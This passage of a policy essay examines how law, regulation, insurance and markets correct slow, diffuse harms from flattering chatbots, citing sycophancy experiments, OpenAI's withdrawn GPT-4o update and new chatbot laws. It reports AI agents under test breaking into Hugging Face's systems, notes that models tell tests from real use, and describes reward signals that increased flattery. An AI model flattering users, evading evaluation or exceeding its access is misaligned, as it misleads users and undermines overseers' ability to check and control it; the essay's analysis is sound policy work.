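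The woman who skipped her appointment could therefore claim if her illness got worse. The man who left his job could not, unless he developed a recognised psychological illness, and a general decline in people's judgement would give nobody a claim. Even the woman might have to argue that bad advice can make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive likewise excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, but a chatbot that composes its own advice is much harder to separate from that advice.

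Time limits matter for delayed harms. People have three years to claim after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and they must generally claim within ten years of the product coming onto the market. That second limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules, so courts will have to decide when an update turns one into a new product. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that some member states were also behind with their national laws in late October 2026, with Spain at an early stage.

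A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI under national law, including for losses that the product rules leave out, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has adopted its own version, and since 30 September 2026 its courts have been able to order disclosure and presume causation in claims over AI (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

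### Whether a few severe cases can protect everyone

A defender of liability could argue that it can protect most victims of diffuse harm even though they will never win a case. Lawsuits over a few severe injuries can force a company to open its files, and one design change then protects every user. The Meta case supports this argument. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that the company settled a day after Instagram's head faced questions in court about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. The changes under the settlement apply to teenagers who never sued, and Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that lawmakers had long wanted such protections but could not require them.

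The reply depends on what companies actually change.

| Company | Change after the lawsuits | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | Open-ended chat for adults |
| OpenAI | Stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s | Relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later |
| Meta | Agreed to block teenagers at night, hide counts of likes by default and offer a feed without personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll |

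Regulators and legislators were also investigating chatbots, so the pressure did not come from lawsuits alone. These changes are still real, and they came much faster than the removal of lead from petrol. All three companies concentrated on minors, and the chatbot developers on the most dangerous conversations, so the changes do very little for adults who want career advice.

One would expect this from a company that responds to the cost of claims. In an earlier invented example, the chatbot's agreeableness led to 12 more suicides a year. If the developer paid $5 million in damages for each, it would pay $60 million a year. Suppose a filter for conversations about suicide would cost $10 million and prevent 10 of the 12 deaths. The developer would install the filter, because it would save $50 million in damages. Only $10 million of liability would then be left, so the developer would have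 no financial reason to give up $200 million in subscriptions by changing the chatbot's tone. The 1.5 million bad decisions would therefore continue.

Settlements also limit what becomes public. Snap's confidential agreement spared its chief executive from testifying, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health*. Meta's settlement with the states lets an independent auditor inspect its raw data, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the audit reports to stay confidential. In that case, parents and outside scientists could not check whether the changes had worked. They have reason to check, because the Cybersafety Research Center audited dozens of earlier safety tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short, PBS reports.

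A remedy can also harm people who were not parties to the case. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that Meta will have to estimate the age of all its users, including adults. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may also turn away a teenager who has nobody else to talk to.

The states' claims about sycophancy could still make liability reach the chatbot's everyday tone, because an order or settlement on that point could apply to every conversation. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas most states didn't sue Meta until Instagram was 13 years old. If the eight newer cases take 34 months, as the one against Meta did, they will end in August 2029. At the invented rate, users will have made more than 4 million further bad decisions by then.

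## What regulators can do and how fast

A legislature or regulator can set one rule for every developer at once without waiting for a plaintiff, even for a harm too small for anyone to sue over. Governments have passed enough laws on AI to give some idea of how long this takes.

### Two laws and their timetables

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Providers have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment postponing them. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their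 own safety laws. More than half of the time between the proposal and either date falls after the Act's adoption.

California moved much faster on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. A state senator introduced SB 243 the following January, and the governor signed it in October 2025. Operators must now have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind children every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break.

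| Law | Clock starts | Adopted | Main duties apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, sensitive uses | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 |
| California SB 243 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 14 |
| New York companion chatbot law | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | October 2026 | January 2027 | 26 |
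| California SB 1119 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | September 2026 | July 2027 | 32 |

Each of these periods is only part of the full correction lag. Employers were screening applicants with software well before April 2021, and Character.AI opened to the public 39 months before SB 243 took effect. Even after a legal duty takes effect, it may change very little in practice.

Even so, the gap between SB 243's 14 months and the AI Act's 79 is large. SB 243 had to pass only one state's legislature, covered a narrow subject, and had supporters who could cite a child's death. The AI Act covers many industries in 27 countries, and it took about as long as an average American workplace standard.

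Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 243 does much to protect someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job. Career advice is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. SB 243 is mainly about children and suicide.

### Laws against flattery

In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which replaced SB 243's duties towards children with a much longer list. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators who admit children will have to assess the risks before they release a new chatbot, and to limit each child to two hours a day by default. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that independent auditors will have to check the operators' work.

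SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery" of children, according to FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. New York's law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, forbids companion chatbots from flattering anyone under 18. The state attorney general can sue, and a court could shut the chatbot down, the Associated Press reports in *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

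New York's ban will take effect 20 months after OpenAI released the overly flattering update it had to roll back. That is very quick for a harm of this kind, and is evidence for the normal-technology view. But the ban protects only children. The California law lets an operator skip age checks if it gives every user a child's protections, which would cover adults too. The operator would then have to apply the two-hour limit to everyone it did not know to be an adult, so most operators will presumably prefer to check ages.

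FIRE, a free-speech group, objects that nobody can say how much praise is excessive. It points out that in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The objection would be stronger against a law that protected adults, because the state has less reason to control what adults hear.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains the choice between a rule, which states in advance exactly what is forbidden, and a standard, which leaves a court to apply a general idea such as reasonableness. A rule allowing one compliment per reply would be clear, but a chatbot could obey it and still endorse every bad plan. A standard such as "excessive" can still apply after several generations of chatbots, though developers won't know exactly what it means until courts have decided some cases. A legislature could avoid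 some of this trouble by requiring developers to test for flattery and publish the results.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

State laws matter only if the federal government lets them stand. Congress can pre-empt them by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barring states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

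A White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. But federal pressure seems to have had an effect. In Utah, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

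In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating against people. The law would have addressed a diffuse harm, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell that software treated her unfairly. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled or the original duties had taken effect, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving notice.

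Congress has been moving away from broad pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports for developers of the largest models. A state law requiring those developers to publish tests for flattery might well count as risk transparency and so be blocked.

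In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without Obernolte. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, too few to override a presidential veto on their own.

The industry's best argument for a single national law is that state laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the head of a trade group complained of laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. Such conflicts hurt small firms most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that states need to be able to respond to new risks and that "three years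 is a lifetime in AI".

By early December 2026, pre-emption had weakened or stopped some state laws, but no federal statute had overridden any, and the new chatbot laws were still standing. Enforcement has also increased. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the eight states suing OpenAI want courts to make it change how ChatGPT behaves and accuse it of creating a public nuisance.

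A company can also be gone before a regulator's remedy arrives. In November Character.AI was planning to auction its platform along with the chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The chats are intensely private, but they are also much of the evidence of what the chatbot did to its users.

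### A visible harm: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage provide enough detail for a fairly exact timeline. METR and Redwood, which appear in the table, are outside research groups.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Did it bind OpenAI? |
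|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The break-in takes place | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | No |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | No |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | No |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | No |
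| 29 September | OpenAI and other companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | No, the accord is voluntary |
| 30 September | An FTC official confirms an inquiry into the AI industry | Not unless it leads to an order |

Detecting and attributing the break-in took nine days in total, compared with about half a century for the harm from leaded petrol. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the inquiry was not simply a response to the break-in.

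Users noticed GPT-4o's sudden turn to flattery, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Their emotional reliance on the model grew gradually, and more than a year passed before the company claimed to have reduced it. OpenAI could change the model just as quickly in both cases, so how visible each problem was probably explains much of the difference in speed.

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own logs and engineers, and it could make a public complaint that OpenAI had to answer. A person who has received bad advice has none of these advantages. OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, but it has less reason to curb flattery because users tend to like it.

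Visibility did not produce a binding remedy either. OpenAI chose how long to pause. Nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had passed no law in response. But eight states cited AI cybersecurity incidents in their October lawsuits, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, so a court may eventually impose one.

Visible incidents may also lead regulators to focus on acute harms. Lau and colleagues describe a new group of House members who plan to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions, and a business group that wants mandatory incident reports. Both ideas are sensible, but they would miss a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable, because there would be no incident to report.

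### The evidence dilemma and the case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early at the risk of making a useless rule and waiting while people remain exposed. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Testing before release only partly helps. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release.

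A break-in produces evidence as soon as it does damage, but a diffuse harm can continue for years without producing clear evidence. This delay makes both sides of the dilemma worse.

The best argument for waiting comes from finance, where a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that a regulator has a similar option, because it can act now or wait until it knows more. Passing a rule gives up that flexibility, so the rule's benefits must outweigh this loss as well as its direct drawbacks. He adds that people have some protection in the meantime, because consumer law, product recalls and hundreds of federal documents already apply to AI.

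Suppose a rule against flattery would cost $200 million a year and is equally likely to prevent $600 million of harm a year or none. A two-year study would show which. The table compares five policies over ten years, ignoring interest.

| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | $1.0 billion |
| Study for two years, then pass the rule only if flattery does harm | $1.6 billion |
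| Do the same, but the rule's yearly cost doubles in the meantime | $0.8 billion |
| Wait two years without a study, then pass the rule anyway | $0.8 billion |
| Pass a temporary rule now, study, and renew it only if flattery does harm | $1.8 billion |

Passing the rule now would bring expected benefits of $300 million a year at a cost of $200 million a year, for a net gain of $1 billion over the decade. Waiting for the study forgoes two years of benefits, but it avoids the risk of paying for a useless rule for ten years. Rinehart is right that this flexibility can be worth a lot.

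Waiting loses value as the technology becomes entrenched. If other products and people's habits come to depend on the flattering chatbot, the same rule will cost more to apply later. In this example, waiting becomes worse than acting at once if the rule's yearly cost rises above $350 million. Waiting is also worse if nobody does the study, because the option to act on new information is worth nothing if none arrives. Rinehart's argument therefore also supports paying for the research.

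Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, gives other reasons for restraint. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that lawmakers can't gather the scattered knowledge they would need to write good rules for AI. For example, scientists have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people. Large companies also tend to capture regulation, because they supply the expertise and can recommend rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. He would let innovation go ahead and have courts apply old principles of negligence and fraud after someone has been harmed.

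His warning about capture is convincing. But he assumes that the benefits of innovation are usually spread out and slow to appear, while the risks are "often immediate, visible, and exaggerated". The opposite is true of an agreeable chatbot, because users enjoy the help and praise straight away, while the harm is scattered and slow to appear. Few of these cases would reach the courts he prefers, because hardly anyone would sue.

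The example of alcohol also weakens his argument. If a century of research has not settled that question, a government that waits for proof about chatbots may wait indefinitely. To avoid that, it would have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

### Building resilience

A government can still prepare for trouble when it can't predict a harm or safely wait for proof. This is the aim of resilience, which Marchant and Stevens define as a system's ability to keep its main functions and values under strain, even if the system changes.

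In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with computer security. Teenagers could bring down major websites on the early internet. Companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, fixing flaws faster, and improving their browsers and operating systems. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free to download for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

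Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in their 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, but the detailed proposals in the 2026 reply still concern hacking and biological attacks. Those methods do not transfer easily to diffuse harms. Someone can prove that a security flaw exists by exploiting it once, but showing that an AI gave a flattering reply does not show that the reply did any damage.

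A reward for finding flaws could still work if it paid for repeatable tests. A researcher might give a chatbot the same business plan twice, first as the user's own idea and then as a stranger's. If the chatbot consistently rated the plan higher when it was presented as the user's, that would be good evidence of flattery, and anyone could repeat the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience would require Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn schools, hospitals and small offices about new dangers. Emergency powers look attractive by comparison because the president can use them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, but it also means that the public pays and a developer has no extra reason to fix the fault.

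### Soft law, sunset clauses and triggers

Several legal designs aim to shorten the lag. The quickest is soft law (guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court directly enforces). Marchant argues for it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). In discussions he had joined 15 years earlier, some people insisted on binding law for nanotechnology, but the United States still had none. Soft law can apply across borders, and whoever writes it can drop the parts that fail.

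Soft law works when somebody can enforce it indirectly. Scientists follow agreed standards for stem cell research because leading journals refuse to publish work that breaks them. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and a court may treat the guideline as the measure of reasonable care. But Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept.

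Marchant also concedes that companies are much less willing to follow a guideline that hurts their profits, such as a promise not to manipulate people. They would have the same reason to resist a guideline against flattery that keeps subscribers. The White House accord will face the same problem if its auditors recommend something expensive.

A sunset clause allows a legislature to act early without committing itself permanently. California's four-year ban on toys with chatbots gives researchers time to study them before many children own one. In the invented example, the temporary rule had the highest value, at $1.8 billion. That value depends on a study taking place while the rule is in force and on the legislature reading it. If legislators renew the rule automatically, as they often do, its value falls to $1 billion, the same as that of a permanent rule. A total ban leaves researchers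 with no users to study, so a temporary rule should exempt a small, carefully monitored trial.

Rules can also take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Liu imagines a warehouse company that has to report the hours its robots and workers spend on each kind of task. If robot hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10 per cent, a review begins. The response might include notice to workers and retraining that the company helps pay for. Because legislators have already agreed on the threshold, the review can begin without another political argument.

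Liu admits that nobody has validated these numbers and that companies could manipulate the figures they report. The FRONTIER Act covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that is easier to check. But that threshold measures the size of the model, and a small companion chatbot could flatter people as badly as a large one.

A trigger for regulatory action on flattery would have to be based on what happens to users, measured for instance by comparing randomly chosen groups on two versions of the chatbot. Suppose a regulator tracks 20 outcomes, such as debts and missed medical appointments, and acts whenever any of them passes the usual statistical test. If the new version is harmless and the outcomes are independent, each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

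Requiring a second, separate test to confirm the first would cut the risk of a false alarm to about 5 per cent. But it would also take longer and reduce the chance of catching a real effect on any one outcome from 80 per cent to 64 per cent. A regulator could reasonably let one positive result start an inquiry and require two before it orders a change.

### Slowing development itself

If institutions can't speed up enough, AI companies could slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,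 and President Trump rejected guardrails on AI.

So far this is soft law, and companies can withdraw from it. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break competition law unless a government approved it. In their lawsuits, the eight states ask for a more forceful version, which would restrict OpenAI's development of AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that such models are aligned with human values. A court that granted this would be making a technical judgement that researchers cannot yet make with confidence.

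Narayanan and Kapoor object that rivals, especially governments, can match the leading models within months, and that the public can soon download models nearly as good. Restrictions would therefore gain little time unless they also covered those models, and governments would need more and more power to enforce them. This is a serious objection to controlling dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one to a short delay that gives hospitals or power companies time to strengthen their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a delay can be useful.

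The main difficulty with the agreeable chatbot is that the harm comes from a product already in use. A six-month pause in training would leave it just as flattering, and at the hypothetical rate, its users would make another 750,000 bad decisions during the pause.

Less frequent releases would help more. If a developer replaces its model every three months, a year-long comparison with the old version mixes the effects of four models, and researchers may be unable to tell which one caused the harm. Keeping each version for a year would make the cause much easier to identify, but any fault would also last longer unless the developer could repair it separately. Evaluators inside the company could run the comparison themselves if their contract let them study ordinary advice as well as hacking and biological weapons.

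## What markets and developers correct on their own

A developer might make its chatbot less flattering without a regulator's order if it expected to lose customers otherwise. Competition often corrects faults this way. If a phone's battery dies by noon, the owner notices, writes a bad review and buys another brand next time, so the manufacturer has to improve the battery or lose sales. But this works only if customers can see the defect, dislike it and have something better to switch to.

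In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of their examples was having an appendix removed. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so he never learns whether he needed the operation. Someone who sells a credence good can do poor work for years without losing customers.

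Personal advice from a chatbot is largely a credence good, meaning one whose quality people cannot judge even after using it. A man who leaves his job on a chatbot's advice never finds out how things would have gone if he had stayed. Experience would hardly help users even if they could recognise every mistake. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 10,000 led to a bad decision, someone who asked for advice once a week would wait about 190 years, on average, for the first one.

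A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes and see whether it works, so a developer whose model writes broken code will soon lose programmers to a rival. The market can therefore put strong pressure on developers to improve a chatbot's code, but almost none to improve its career advice, which users can't easily judge.

### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the safer ones did better. Waymo had a reputation for caution, and by April 2025 it had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was about to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early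 to say how much its approach would hurt the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these results, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. It isn't obvious that customers did the correcting, either. A passenger learns almost nothing about a car's safety from a few uneventful rides, so safety is partly a credence good here too. But crashes are public, investigators can usually trace them to a company, and officials can take away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role as small but helpful, though it seems to have been larger in Cruise's case.

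Competition in social media made things worse when TikTok's success pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with more recommended content. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame the difficulty of attribution, but they also point out that people have had more than a century to decide what they expect of transport companies. In the early decades of the car, nobody thought safety was the manufacturer's job. People have had only a few years to form expectations about chatbots.

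Some chatbot faults are as obvious as a car crash, while others are hard to notice, like the harms of social media. When Grok posted abuse, a screenshot was enough to embarrass the company. Flattery is more like the social media case, and in one respect it is harder to notice, because people can count the hours they waste on a feed but have no similarly easy way to measure flattery.

### How OpenAI released a flattering update

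In an apparent counterexample, OpenAI responded to customer complaints in April 2025 by withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to favor the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

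The new version did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release, including automated tests of its behaviour, which generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while everyone else kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

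Some of the OpenAI staff who try out each model by hand warned that the new version felt slightly off, and employees set up an internal chat channel to discuss its flattery. The company released it anyway because the users in the test had liked it.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of ChatGPT's model on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

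OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. This is an improvement, and no law required it. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it won't help much with bad advice that they never recognise as bad. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought a full solution would require more substantial changes in how companies train their models.

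### The flattery that stayed

Users noticed the April update because it suddenly made the chatbot more flattering. If the chatbot had always been that flattering, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

OpenAI's next step shows how a steadier level of flattery can survive complaints that remove the latest increase. The company restored a version from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included the March one. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The March version was again the default for hundreds of millions of people, and the default became less validating only when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, about 14 weeks later.

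A developer could also reach the April level of flattery without an outcry by making the model more flattering in ten small monthly steps. Each A/B test would probably show that users slightly preferred the newer version, and no single step would be large enough to mock.

Market pressure had little to do with the changes in GPT-5. OpenAI had received reports of users in distress, and its study with MIT had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though it didn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

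*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how customers then complained, leading the company to bring the old model back for paying users within days. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Some of the unhappy customers wanted higher usage limits, not flattery. A chatbot can also be warm without endorsing a bad plan, but a company that is losing customers has little time to separate warmth from flattery.

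### Experiments on agreeable chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how common flattery is and how it affects people. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests and statements. Among replies that took a clear side, the models endorsed the user's conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that each of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

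An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) dates the GPT-4o model in these tests to November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The tests therefore measured a level of flattery that had not caused a backlash.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, they talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people whose AI approved of their conduct with people whose AI disapproved.

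| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A notice that users are talking to software would therefore probably not protect them from flattery.

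Participants also preferred the AI that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They called it objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the disapproving AI. As one would expect with a credence good, people couldn't see the defect even when the researchers had deliberately put it there.

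However, this comparison is extreme. The disapproving AI in the live experiment was instructed to treat people's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the gap may come from its harshness. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Cheng's participants answered different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but the second study's findings are a reason to expect smaller effects from flattery alone. In the live experiment, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, and participants reported what they intended to do rather than what they later did.

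Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer experiment in which 1,364 Americans talked about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or had no AI. Those with the flattering AI reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social life than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. Few users would notice a difference this small, so they would be unlikely to cancel a subscription because of it.

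### What competition rewards

When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim's AIs without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The other 45 per cent chose a neutral or challenging AI, so there seems to be a market for a more candid chatbot. But such a chatbot would protect only the people who chose it, and those who most need to hear an objection may be the least likely to choose it.

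More recent experiments suggest a limit to how much flattery customers reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people discuss political topics or improve an email with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version answered correctly 82 per cent of the time, the version without special instructions 60 per cent, and the most flattering version 9 per cent.

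Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the studies could easily have missed moderate differences.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and fear a cycle in which flattery wins approval and training on that approval makes models flatter more. Naveed and Fain's results support the first claim better than the second. A developer seems to lose approval by removing flattery, but may gain little by adding much more. If so, competition would keep flattery near its present level rather than push it up without limit, and the hypothetical chatbot's 1.5 million bad decisions a year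 would continue.

Better information could change what customers choose. Crash-test ratings help buyers compare cars, and an independent laboratory could publish how often each chatbot endorses a bad plan. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Ibrahim's participants did not know which AI was built to flatter them, and some might have chosen differently if they had. A rating would have the most effect when people are deciding which chatbot to pay for, and probably less when they are upset and want sympathy.

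### What insurers can price

Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harm, and insurance can turn the risk of being sued into a regular premium. An insurer bases the premium on the number and cost of the claims it expects from a customer, plus its own expenses and a margin. A factory with sprinklers pays less because insurers have seen enough fires to know that sprinklers reduce the damage. Insurers could likewise charge a business less for using a safer chatbot if past claims showed which chatbots were safer.

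For now, many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. According to the law firm Fenwick, older policies often covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it, and insurers are now stating what they cover or, more often, what they exclude. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes a business's general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

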